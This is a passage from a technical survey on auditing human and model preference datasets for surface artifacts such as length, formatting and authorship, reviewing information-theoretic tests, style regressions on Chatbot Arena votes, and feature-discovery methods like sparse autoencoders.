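Zhang and colleagues use these quantities to define tests for a dataset. Let Φ(X) be a feature of the input, such as length, and Φ′(X) the input with that feature removed. Each test compares an estimate with a small tolerance, ε = 0.01 bits, because estimates from finite data can fall slightly above or below zero.

| Test | Inputs the models receive | Passes when |
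|---|---|---|
| Applicability | The feature alone, compared with a blank | I_V(Φ(X) → Y) > ε, so the feature helps predict the label |
| Sufficiency | The feature plus the full input, compared with the feature alone | I_V(X → Y \| Φ(X)) < ε, so the full input adds nothing |
| Exclusivity | The input without the feature, compared with a blank | I_V(Φ′(X) → Y) < ε, so the rest of the input is useless alone |
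| Necessity | The input without the feature plus the full input, compared with the input without the feature | I_V(X → Y \| Φ′(X)) > ε, so restoring the feature helps |

The vertical bar means "given", as in I_V(X → Y | Φ(X)) = H_V(Y | Φ(X)) − H_V(Y | Φ(X) ∪ {X}). To compute the last term, the researchers join the feature and the full input into one text.

The way to isolate or remove a feature depends on the feature. For a set of words, such as profanity, the applicability test keeps those words and masks or drops everything else, while the exclusivity test does the reverse. For length, the applicability test gives the model only the difference in word count, while the exclusivity and necessity tests repeat the shorter response until it is as long as the other.

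A dataset builder may want a test to fail. If length should be irrelevant, for example, the applicability test for length should fail. The full checklist has ten tests: these four, their opposites, and a pair that check whether the input as a whole is informative.

Together, the tests can separate two situations that a surface-only classifier cannot. When the bulleted response always wins, bullets alone give 1 bit and the full text adds nothing, so bullets are applicable and sufficient in either situation. If every pair is surface-only, removing the bullets leaves two identical texts and 0 bits, so bullets are also exclusive and necessary. If every pair is confounded, and the models can recognise a correct answer, removing the bullets still leaves 1 bit, so bullets are neither exclusive nor necessary. Real datasets are less extreme. In the Reddit dataset SHP, for instance, length is applicable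 and necessary but neither sufficient nor exclusive.

The conclusion depends on how well the feature is removed and on the models used in the test. Repetition may leave some length information behind, because a model that recognises the repeated passage can tell which response used to be shorter. Mask symbols can have the same effect if their number reveals how many words they replaced. A model too weak to tell a correct answer from a wrong one would give an estimate of 0 bits for the confounded dataset after the bullets are removed, making the dataset look surface-only.

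### Sorting individual pairs

Anyone who wants to remove or rewrite pairs needs a result for each one, and two checks together can give a rough one. The content check is whether the two responses mean the same thing once their formatting is stripped. The surface check is which response a surface-only classifier predicts was preferred, when trained without that pair. To cover a whole dataset, an auditor can divide the prompts into five groups and score each group with a classifier trained on the other four. Scoring pairs with a classifier that was trained on them would make them look too predictable.

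The last column applies the two checks to the 1,000 pairs in the worked example, with invented results for the content check.

| Same content? | Surface features favor | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chosen response | Surface-only | 100 |
| Yes | Rejected response | Unexplained | 35 |
| No | Chosen response | Confounded | 580 |
| No | Rejected response | Counterexample | 285 |

An unexplained pair also appears to differ only in surface features, but its label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data. The annotator may have been careless, the list may be missing a feature, or the check may have missed a difference in content.

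The content check can miss real changes in meaning or flag harmless ones. Removing formatting can remove meaning, for example when a hyphen is a minus sign or when numbering gives the order of steps. A comparison based on overall similarity may treat "water boils at a lower temperature" and "water boils at a higher temperature" as nearly the same because only one word differs. A strict judge may treat a harmless paraphrase as a change of content. When Namjoo and colleagues had a model check whether restyled false answers still made the same claim, it flagged 40 of 111. One flagged rewrite had narrowed a claim about juice cleanses to people with a sluggish liver. The researchers treated the flags as advice and used a check against sources to decide whether each answer was true or false.

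Small error rates matter when surface-only pairs are rare. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs really have the same content, and the check finds 90 of them but also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 900. It would then report 135 pairs, and a third of them would be mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava reduce this kind of error in their edits by using one model to remove a feature, a different model to check that the meaning has survived, and code to check that the feature is gone.

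The surface check has a different weakness because it can agree with the label by luck. The classifier picks the chosen response in 680 pairs, but guessing would get about 500, so the surface features match the label by coincidence in many of the pairs sorted as confounded. PVI helps because it distinguishes a predicted probability of 0.9 from one of 0.51.

Neither check establishes which response has better content. A pair in which bold text wins despite worse content would count as confounded, and a pair with a wrong label can look like a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues computed PVI for Anthropic's harmlessness data with a model that saw the full text. They read the eight pairs with the lowest PVI and judged three to be mislabelled and three ambiguous. Auditors should therefore read a sample of counterexample pairs before relying on them.

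Correctly labelled counterexample pairs are valuable because they expose models that rely on surface features. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for test pairs whose chosen response is longer (58% of the total) and those whose chosen response is shorter. Always choosing the longer response gets every pair in the first group right and every pair in the second wrong. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the overwhelming majority of a reward model's most confident mistakes on its training pairs came from following length. Namjoo and colleagues tested their six-feature classifier on 131 pairs, generated by a language model, in which the false answers had the surface features typical of true ones, and it chose the false answer in every pair.

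Some methods replace the two checks with a single score. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) compares the gap between two responses on one stated criterion with the gap in their overall quality. It treats a small ratio as a sign that style or another confounder is producing the preference. This works only if style does not affect the judge's score on the criterion.

Every version needs thresholds, and no statistical rule determines them. A cut-off of 0.5 on the surface prediction puts every pair in one of the four groups, including pairs that the classifier predicts with little confidence. Requiring a probability of at least 0.7 for one response makes the groups more reliable but leaves many pairs unsorted. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who plans to delete confounded pairs may want a strict threshold to avoid losing useful content, while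 someone choosing pairs for human review can accept more false alarms.

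## Audits of existing datasets with features chosen in advance

Several groups have measured how well length, formatting or authorship predicts the labels in widely used preference datasets. Emojis had almost no predictive value, while one classifier matched a fine-tuned language model without taking any words as input.

### Length in Reddit votes and crowdworker ratings

Zhang and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind in the checklist paper. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, on the Reddit dataset SHP to predict the chosen comment from different inputs, and measured the usable information in each input.

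| Input to the model (SHP) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.117 |
| Difference in word count alone | 0.066 |
| Full text, beyond the difference in word count | 0.069 |
| Text with the lengths made equal | 0.031 |
| Full text, beyond the equal-length text | 0.073 |

If every prediction had the same confidence, the 0.066 bits from length alone would correspond to an accuracy of about 65%, and the 0.117 bits from the full text to about 70%. Length alone therefore predicts Reddit votes almost as well as the full text, although neither predicts them well.

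The second and third rows add up to 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 for the full text. This is not a contradiction. Write Φ for the difference in word count. The definitions of the two quantities share a term that cancels when one adds them:

I_V(Φ → Y) + I_V(X → Y | Φ) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Φ ∪ {X}).

The sum is the information that the text and an explicit word count provide together. It can exceed the information in the text alone because T5-base receives the word count directly and doesn't have to derive it from the text.

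Estimation error could also explain the excess, and the last two rows contain some. By the same cancellation, they add up to 0.104 bits, the estimated information in the equal-length text and the original text together. The true value cannot be lower than that for the original text alone, because a model could always ignore the equal-length copy. The estimate is 0.013 bits lower, so imperfect training or a limited test sample must account for at least that much. The 0.018-bit excess in the first sum is not much larger. Length supplies roughly half of the usable information in SHP, but the data do not support a more precise figure.

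On the helpfulness part of Anthropic's crowdworker data, length alone gave 0.037 bits and the text added 0.079, so length accounted for about a third of the total. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length artifact is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data. Two datasets are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since people wrote the responses in one and language models wrote them in the other.

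They also tested whether rare words predict Reddit votes. Word rarity gave only 0.006 bits of information across SHP, below the tolerance of 0.01, but it exceeded that in some specialist forums, including *askscience* and *askcarguys*.

For UltraFeedback, T5-base extracted only 0.0247 bits from the full text. The dataset could still contain artifacts, because a surface feature that gave 0.02 bits would account for most of what T5-base could learn.

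### Format counts in four datasets

A simpler kind of audit needs no classifier. Zhang and colleagues, in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted how often various formats occur in the chosen and rejected responses of UltraFeedback and three other datasets:

- RLHFlow-Preference combines eight open datasets, including SHP, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data.
- LMSYS-Arena contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models to their own prompt.
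- AlpacaEval compares responses from 258 models with responses from GPT-4 on 805 prompts, and GPT-4 is also the judge.

Each cell below gives the figure for chosen responses, then for rejected responses. The words column gives the average word count, and the other columns give the percentage of responses that contain each format.

| Dataset | Words | Bold | Lists | Exclamation marks | Links | Emojis |
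|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | 167 / 140 | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 15.41 / 15.93 | 2.15 / 1.89 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| LMSYS-Arena | 192 / 160 | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 18.52 / 15.77 | 1.20 / 1.08 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| AlpacaEval | 325 / 239 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 23.34 / 21.84 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 1.99 / 1.40 |
| UltraFeedback | 198 / 175 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 22.50 / 23.96 | 3.17 / 2.32 | 1.08 / 1.00 |

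These percentages determine Acc_f for each format. Bold text in AlpacaEval has a gap of 26 points, so it predicts the label 63% of the time. No other format in the table exceeds 56%. Lists predict between 53% and 54% of the labels in LMSYS-Arena and UltraFeedback, and emojis are close to chance in every dataset.

Chosen responses have a higher average word count than rejected ones in all four datasets, by 13% in UltraFeedback, about 20% in RLHFlow-Preference and LMSYS-Arena, and 36% in AlpacaEval. These averages do not show how accurately length alone would identify the chosen response, since a few very long responses can raise an average.

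The large gap for bold text in AlpacaEval could come from GPT-4's writing style rather than its preferences as a judge. Every pair contains a reference response from GPT-4, so if the reference usually wins, for any reason, features of its style will be overrepresented in the chosen responses. The experiments with surface-only pairs suggest that GPT-4 may well favor bold text as a judge too, but the two explanations can't be separated using the counts alone.

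Zhang and colleagues conclude that humans and GPT-4 both prefer longer responses, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening such as "Sure", and that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger. They also conclude that GPT-4 prefers emojis and links, while humans do not. The table only partly supports these conclusions. Human voters in LMSYS-Arena also chose responses with emojis and links slightly more often, although the gaps of about 0.1 points are close to what chance could produce. The gap for exclamation marks is larger among human voters than in AlpacaEval, and it reverses in UltraFeedback.

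They also describe UltraFeedback as less biased. GPT-4 rated each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average of the four ratings determined the label. They suggest that a judge required to rate truthfulness has less room to reward appearance than one that only picks a favorite. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several such qualities separately, provides some support. When two responses differed only in whether they had a list, it scored the one with the list higher 50.5% of the time. But it scored responses with bold text higher 98% of the time, so separate ratings don't always prevent format bias.

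The comparison with AlpacaEval is also weaker evidence than it looks. Few UltraFeedback responses contain bold text, so the judge has little opportunity to favor it. Lists are common in both datasets, and UltraFeedback's gap for them, 6.6 points, is smaller than AlpacaEval's 11.8 but close to the 7.2 among human voters.

In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues also counted formats in RewardBench, a collection of pairs for testing reward models. In 8.4% of the pairs in its safety category, only the rejected response has a list, and in 3.7% only the chosen response has one. The other figures they report are smaller. Because these percentages are so low, a reward model that strongly favors lists could still score well on the benchmark.

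### Style and votes on Chatbot Arena

A count for one feature can partly reflect another. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so a preference for length would also make lists look popular. A regression that includes several features can separate their effects.

The team that runs Chatbot Arena did this in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The site ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength. The team added style features, so that the probability of a vote for response A over response B becomes

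P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z),

where β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z lists the differences in style and γ holds one coefficient per feature. The features are the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Each enters as the difference between the two responses divided by their sum, then normalized. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

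| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Controlling for length cuts the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers or for something that goes with them. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of one, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning between equally strong models from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it to less than 51%.

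Even small coefficients can change the rankings on a leaderboard where the top models have similar scores. When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the analysis to emojis and tone. The coefficient was 0.238 for length and −0.004 for emojis, which agrees with the small gap in the format counts. Tone mattered a little more. A language model sorted answers into five levels from very negative to very positive, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. However, tone is probably not a pure surface feature. LMArena's example of a very negative answer correctly tells the user that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. A user who dislikes that answer may dislike its bluntness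 or the correction itself.

The team did not report how well style alone predicts individual votes. Liu (2026) measured this in a personal blog post. He fitted a logistic regression to about 98,000 votes from a later release, using 11 features that include word count, sentence length, formatting and measures of flattery and hedging. The AUC was 0.656. Liu does not say whether he calculated it on held-out votes, but 11 coefficients are unlikely to overfit 98,000 votes by much. Word count was the strongest predictor, and the flattery score had no significant effect.

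Liu also reports a McFadden R² of 0.044, meaning that the features reduce the average surprise of the outcome by 4.4%. If each position wins about half the time, the starting surprise is one bit, so all 11 features together supply about 0.044 bits per vote, roughly what T5-base got from length alone in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Liu infers that around 96% of the variation is due to something other than style and that quality clearly matters. Quality probably does matter, but this does not follow from the 96% figure, because much of the remaining variation could be disagreement between voters that no feature predicts.

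Better models may write longer answers. To test whether this explains style's predictive power, Liu looked at votes between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. The AUC for style fell to 0.585, and the AUC for predicting from the models' win rates fell to 0.53. He infers from the difference that style predicts votes independently of model quality. But choosing models with similar win rates guarantees that win rates will predict little. Two models equally good on average can also differ on a particular prompt, where the longer answer may be the better one.

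LMSYS raises the same problem about its own analysis, which it calls observational. For instance, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better. No regression on existing votes can rule this out, because the data include only the answers that models wrote. Showing that length itself affects votes requires changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and the team proposed randomized trials to do this.

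### Authorship in emotion descriptions

The most striking audit result comes from EmoPrefer, a narrower dataset of video clips, each with two model-written descriptions of the emotions in the clip. Annotators choose the more accurate description, and organizers of a 2026 emotion recognition competition use the dataset to test whether models can predict that choice. A model should need to watch the video to do this well.

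Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, examined 1,625 pairs from the dataset's second version, excluding those that annotators had marked as equal. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and the two in each pair always came from different models. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 18 features giving the descriptions' lengths and the names of the models that wrote them, and compared it with fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models using the same five-fold cross-validation. The scores are weighted F1, on which random guessing gets about 50.

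| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| Author only | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| Length and author | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuned model, text, 12 video frames and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 |

The regression on length and author scores within one point of the model that received text, video and audio. The 95% intervals on the full set are about ±2.5 points, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from the video. Still, a score of 66 is not evidence that a model has checked the descriptions against the clip.

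The regression uses the author's name from the metadata, which the competition withholds, but the text also reveals the author. A TF-IDF classifier identified with 99.5% accuracy which of the seven models had written a description, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Some of that signal may be content, but a language model could still learn to recognise the author from it.

Knowing which model wrote each description helps because the models' win rates range from 32% to 79%. Picking the description by the model with the higher win rate in the training data agrees with the annotator on 66% of pairs. Length does not fully explain these win rates, since the wordiest model wins only 63% of the time.

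Yang and colleagues then examined the 552 pairs where the annotator chose the description by the model with the lower win rate. These serve as counterexample pairs, with authorship in place of a surface feature. The fine-tuned models chose the usual winner's description in 63–80% of them. A judge that did not rely on authorship might do better, but some errors are unavoidable because only one annotator labelled each pair, and mislabelled pairs will tend to fall in this group.

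The main uncertainty is whether some models win more often because annotators like their style or because their descriptions are more accurate. Yang and colleagues tried to settle this by training a reward model with a separate content score that could not correlate with length or with the win rate of the model that wrote the description. The text version of this score got 50.5, about the same as guessing. But they acknowledge that if models with high win rates do describe emotions better, this constraint also removes real differences in quality. They claim that current scores on the benchmark can be reached without the video, but not that the annotators judged by style.

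### Comparing datasets by who wrote and who labelled the responses

The audits used different methods, so the last column below allows only a rough comparison.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who chose between them | Predictive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit voters | Length: 0.066 bits |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | Language models | Crowdworkers | Length: 0.037 bits |
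| Chatbot Arena | Many models | Users who wrote the prompts | 11 style features: about 0.044 bits |
| AlpacaEval | 258 models, each against GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Bold text: 63% accuracy |
| UltraFeedback | Four models per prompt | GPT-4, by four criteria | Lists: 53% accuracy |
| EmoPrefer, second version | Seven models | One annotator per pair | Length and author: weighted F1 of 65.8 |

The type of labeller does not determine how well surface features predict the preferred response. GPT-4 labelled both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, yet the gap for bold text is 26 points in one and half a point in the other. Surface features can predict human labels too, as length does on Reddit and Chatbot Arena.

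How responses are paired seems to matter at least as much. AlpacaEval always compares a model with the same reference, while EmoPrefer always compares two different models. In the first version of EmoPrefer, which had only two models, length alone and author alone each scored 79.7. In the second version, which had seven, author alone scored 65.5. A larger pool of authors may weaken the link between author and label. But the first version also kept only pairs on which three annotators agreed, and cleaner labels are easier to predict.

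Every comparison in the table has this kind of problem because no two datasets differ only in who labelled them. To isolate the labeller's effect, researchers would need people and GPT-4 to judge the same pairs of responses. To isolate the effect of who wrote the responses, they would need the same labellers to judge pairs from one model and pairs from several.

### From a predictive feature to a trained model

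A feature that predicts the labels need not become a preference of the trained model. Zhang and colleagues, in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested two models whose training data they had also audited, using their surface-only pairs for each format. The results do not line up well with the counts:

- FsfairX, a reward model trained on RLHFlow-Preference, preferred bold text 95.5% of the time, although the gap for bold text in that dataset is only 0.7 points.
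- Zephyr-Beta, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, chose lists exactly 50% of the time, despite a gap of 6.6 points in favor of lists.
- Zephyr-Beta preferred exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they are slightly more common in the rejected responses.

Zhang and colleagues describe the two models' biases as consistent with the counts, but Zephyr-Beta's bias on exclamation marks is in the opposite direction. A model may already have biases from earlier training, and a feature's correlation with other features also affects what the model learns. An audit can therefore identify features to test in the trained model but cannot predict the results.

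One can also train models on only part of each response and measure how much their accuracy drops. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated both responses in every pair, keeping the same fraction from the beginning of each. They trained reward models on three datasets truncated this way and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
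|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Preference | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow pair data | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Using only the first half of each response gave overall accuracy equal or close to that of the full responses, and higher on one dataset. However, accuracy changed substantially within parts of the benchmark. For the Skywork data, cutting responses to 40% of their length lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. The similar overall scores therefore don't show that the second half was useless.

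Training with DPO gave a similar pattern. The starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% against a reference model. Training on full responses raised this to 24.9%, and training on the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%. Training on the first quarter gave 21.1%, which was no improvement.

Qi and colleagues call the signal shallow because it is concentrated near the start of the response, and they warn that models trained on truncated data may improve on metrics while moving further from what people value. But a signal near the start can still be substantive. In their own example, two responses disagree about whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, and each gives its answer in the first sentence. Cutting both responses to the same fraction also preserves the ratio of their lengths, so a model can still learn to prefer the longer one. The experiment shows where in the response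 the useful differences lie, but not whether a model is learning from the claim in the first sentence, a stock opening phrase or the relative length.

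## Audits that find the differences without a preset list

An audit with a fixed list of features misses any artifact that nobody thought to list. In the preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model, responses in which a model refers to itself as an AI tend to be rejected. A classifier that counts words, bullets and headings would not detect this. Some audits therefore first find how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, then check which of those differences predict the preference label.

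### Learning the features from the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps.

1. Find the differences. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning and style. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that compresses each difference into 32 features and tries to reconstruct the original from them. "Sparse" means that only about four of the 32 features are nonzero for a typical pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of some property, negative if the second has more, and zero if the property does not distinguish them.

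2. Describe them in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 held-out pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its values.

3. Predict the label. For each feature z, they fit a logistic regression, P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ), where ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the label between responses of equal length.

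On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed the check in step 2. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, only about five passed. Even with the autoencoder, the average correlation between marks and feature values was 0.33, so a description captures only part of what a feature responds to. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading examples.

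The first two steps, which don't use the labels, find what the researchers call *measurable preferences*, the properties that vary between the two responses in a pair. Step 3 finds *expressed preferences*, the properties that predict which response the annotators chose. Bullets, for example, can't become an artifact if no response in the dataset has them, because annotators can't express a preference for them. If some responses do have bullets, whether they predict the chosen response depends on the labels. A developer can therefore check for unwanted differences before paying for any labels.

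How a developer generates responses strongly affects what the labels can measure. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in topic and outlook, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Using a single model did not remove differences in format, since some responses use lists where others use prose.

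### What the features revealed in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's crowdworker data, Reddit votes, PRISM, Community Alignment, the Tulu 3 data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether formatting is associated with correct answers.

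The table lists some of the features they found. The change in win rate compares pairs where the first response has more of the property with pairs where the second has more, holding length constant. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the feature is nonzero.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
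| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Anthropic | Ends with a generic question ("Anything else?") | +8 | 9% |
| PRISM | Does not mention being an AI | +8 | 15% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
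| Tulu 3 | Refers to itself as an AI | −20 | 10% |

A large change in win rate doesn't necessarily make a feature a good predictor across the whole dataset. If the order of the responses doesn't matter, a change of 19 points means that the formatted response wins about 59.5% of the time, and a change of −48 means that the prose response wins 26% of the time. If we count all other pairs as coin tosses, either feature alone would predict about 54% of the labels in its dataset, which is close to the figure for lists in the earlier format counts.

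Movva and colleagues describe a preference for structured formatting as consistent across datasets, but their tables include exceptions. In PRISM, a single response without lists or steps has an estimated advantage of 5 points. In Community Alignment, annotators strongly favor lists overall, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs.

A preset list of surface features would not include the sustainability feature. The examples suggest that the request for diverse values put sustainability into answers where it didn't belong, and that annotators rejected those answers for that reason. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one response opened by urging the user to rent or buy second-hand, and the annotator chose a response that answered the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators identify as center or left-leaning.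 Sustainability is content, so it is not strictly an artifact, but it can mislead a reward model in the same way. The model could learn to mark down environmental advice even when a user has asked for it.

### How much of the signal a few features recover

Movva and colleagues also predicted the labels from all the sparse features together and compared the result with that of a reward model fine-tuned on the full text. They report this comparison for five of the datasets. The share in the last column is the features' gain over an AUC of 0.5, divided by the reward model's gain.

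| Dataset | Sparse features (AUC) | Full embeddings (AUC) | Reward model (AUC) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. For Anthropic's data, most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since the full embeddings already score far below the reward model. The embeddings cover only the responses, and whether a response is good often depends on the prompt. Adding terms that combine prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC on this dataset from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes only part of the gap.

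None of these shares measures artifact separability, because the features include both formatting and content, such as refusals and political tone. To estimate separability, an auditor could sort the features into surface and content groups and refit the regression with only the surface group. Some features would be hard to classify, such as "Gives a brief, non-substantive reply", which describes both length and content.

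Two checks suggest that the features reflect things annotators notice. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a model judge matched the explanation to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The judge ignored direction, so praise for a list would match a feature about avoiding lists. Three outside researchers also reviewed 47 features that predict the label and, by majority, found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that neither check shows that a feature caused anyone's choice.

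### Relabelling the flagged pairs

The method's strongest use so far is on refusals in Chatbot Arena. Most of the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature contain one response that complies with a toxic request and one that justifiably refuses, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was largest and trained a reward model on the resulting data. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing gets 25%), while accuracy on the other parts stayed within the margin of error.

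This shows that the feature found pairs that mattered for training, but not what the reward model learned from them. All the relabelled pairs favor a refusal, so a model could improve its safety score by rewarding stock apologies without learning which requests to refuse. Testing it on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help show which it had learned. The experiment flipped the labels instead of deleting the pairs, so we don't know whether deletion would have worked as well.

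In a separate analysis, the researchers removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused (8.8% of the data). A feature for avoiding sexual content still lowered the win rate by as much as before. Removing refusals alone would therefore have left a related preference in the data.

### Stated principles and model features

The Feedback Forensics toolkit uses principles stated in words, such as "prefers lists". A model annotator marks which response in each pair a principle favors, and the tool compares these annotations with the preference labels. A principle can describe properties that are hard to count in code, such as a flattering tone, but someone has to state it first. Inverse Constitutional AI, a related method by Findeis and colleagues (2025), removes that requirement by using a language model to generate principles from individual pairs.

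Movva and colleagues compared their ten strongest features with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the label, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", and none captured the preference for Markdown or unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena. But when the researchers put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found something the other missed. The comparison did not test Feedback Forensics.

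Any method that uses a model annotator can also mislabel an artifact as a good quality. If the annotator judges bulleted text to be clearer, a principle about clarity will partly measure the use of bullets.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offers a viewer for DPO datasets. It uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the base model's internal activity, before any preference training, and groups similar features into clusters. A badge on each cluster shows whether it tends to be more active on chosen responses, rejected ones, both or neither. The badges use 95% confidence intervals to avoid overclaiming from small samples. The viewer also groups the data by topic and can rank combinations of topic and feature after subtracting the averages for each. This would expose opposite patterns in different topics, which cancel out in dataset-wide counts.

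Goodfire presents the viewer as a way to predict what DPO is most likely to change, based on which differences are strong. This is plausible, since a model should learn most easily from differences it already represents strongly. But the built-in check only tests whether a difference has the same sign in two halves of the dataset, which is much weaker evidence than the claim needs. A feature with no real difference would pass about half the time by chance, and a stable difference may still have little effect on training. Testing the prediction would require training a model with DPO and measuring which features changed, and Goodfire reports no such run.

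### Planting a known artifact

A more direct way to validate an audit is to put an artifact into the data and see whether the audit finds it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports such a test. Its data are single Reddit jokes labelled by whether they received many or few upvotes, rather than pairs of responses, but the same reasoning applies to pairs. The researchers added a footnote mark to the end of 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The mark alone then had an AUC of .70, which is the value the formula of Curci and colleagues gives for these rates.

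They then wrote a criterion that secretly measured the mark but sounded like a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". A model judge scored the jokes on this criterion and on genuine ones, such as whether the joke has an identifiable reveal. They used four statistical tests to try to detect the fake criterion.

| Test | Flags a criterion when | Disguised criterion | Genuine criterion (reveal) |
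|---|---|---|---|
| AUC after scrambling the words | More than .10 from .50 | .51 | .49 |
| Variance explained by length, format and the mark | Above .50 | .89 | .05 |
| Correlation with a character-based classifier | Above .50 | .60 | .22 |
| AUC overall, then within strata | Falls by more than .08 | .70, then .50 | .59, then .59 |

Scrambling is meant to catch criteria that respond to vocabulary or punctuation, because shuffling the words leaves both intact. It missed a criterion based on a punctuation mark because shuffling moved the mark away from the end of the joke, where the judge checked for it. In preference data, scrambling could likewise miss criteria based on an opening apology or a closing question.

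Stratification compared marked jokes only with other marked jokes, and unmarked jokes only with other unmarked ones. The disguised criterion, which had only been measuring the mark, then predicted no better than chance, while the genuine one kept its full predictive value. But both this test and the format regression used an indicator for the mark, so they can confirm a suspicion but would not have helped an auditor who didn't know the mark was there.

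The character-based classifier worked without such a hint. It learned which short sequences of characters predicted a joke's popularity, and the disguised criterion's scores followed its predictions closely enough for the criterion to be flagged. However, it can miss rare artifacts. In 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, its most predictive sequences included the marker "[WIP]", which occurred in 1,848 titles, but not a notice that a bot had left in 85. Only 19% of the changes with that notice counted as accepted, compared with 86% of the rest.

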